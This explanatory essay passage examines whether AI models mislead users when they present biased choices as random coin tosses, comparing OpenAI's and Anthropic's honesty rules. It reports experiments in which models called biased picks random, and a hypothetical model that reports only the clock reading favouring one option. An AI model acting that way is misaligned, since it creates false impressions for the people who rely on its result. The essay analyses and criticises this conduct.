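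These rules define lying by intention, so they don't clearly cover a model that is biased without knowing it. But OpenAI also asked its models to be forthright about their abilities and actions, especially about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Most people would be surprised if a coin landed heads 85% of the time. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

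The 2025 version also contained an example in which a user insists that the model has to pick a side in a debate, or the user will be punished. OpenAI approved a reply in which the model flips "an imaginary coin" and lands on yes. The word "imaginary" makes it clear that there was no coin, and the user hadn't asked for a fair draw. Elsewhere, OpenAI explains that a made-up statistic for a satirical article isn't a lie, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

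The joke is still a little risky because it suggests that the answer came from chance, when the model may have been biased towards that side. The same words would mislead two friends who had asked for a coin toss to settle a real dispute, because they would expect a fair result.

OpenAI allowed users and developers to override the rule against lying with explicit instructions. A user could ask for a pretend coin toss in a story, which deceives nobody. But a user could also tell the model to pick the museum and say the choice was random, then show the reply to a friend. The rule alone would not have prevented this, although OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead others might break its usage policies.

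*Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for its general-access models. In the January 2026 version, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude not to tell even white lies or create false impressions through technically true statements or misleading framing. These standards apply only to sincere statements, so role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying.

The ban on misleading framing matters for random choices because many misleading replies are partly true. A model that tries several readings of a clock and reports only the one that selected the mountain is reporting the clock accurately. "Random pick: the museum" may also be true in the weak sense that software sampled the words. But both replies leave the friends with a false belief about their chances.

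Under either company's rules, a model that can't make a fair draw should therefore not present its pick as one, unless everyone who relies on the result knows that it is pretending. A model with a suitable tool can use it and accurately report what it did. A developer who wants a friendlier reply can show a spinning coin, as long as the real draw decides which side comes up.

Written rules don't guarantee this behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and write that OpenAI is still working to bring its systems closer to it. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, models from both companies described biased picks as random.
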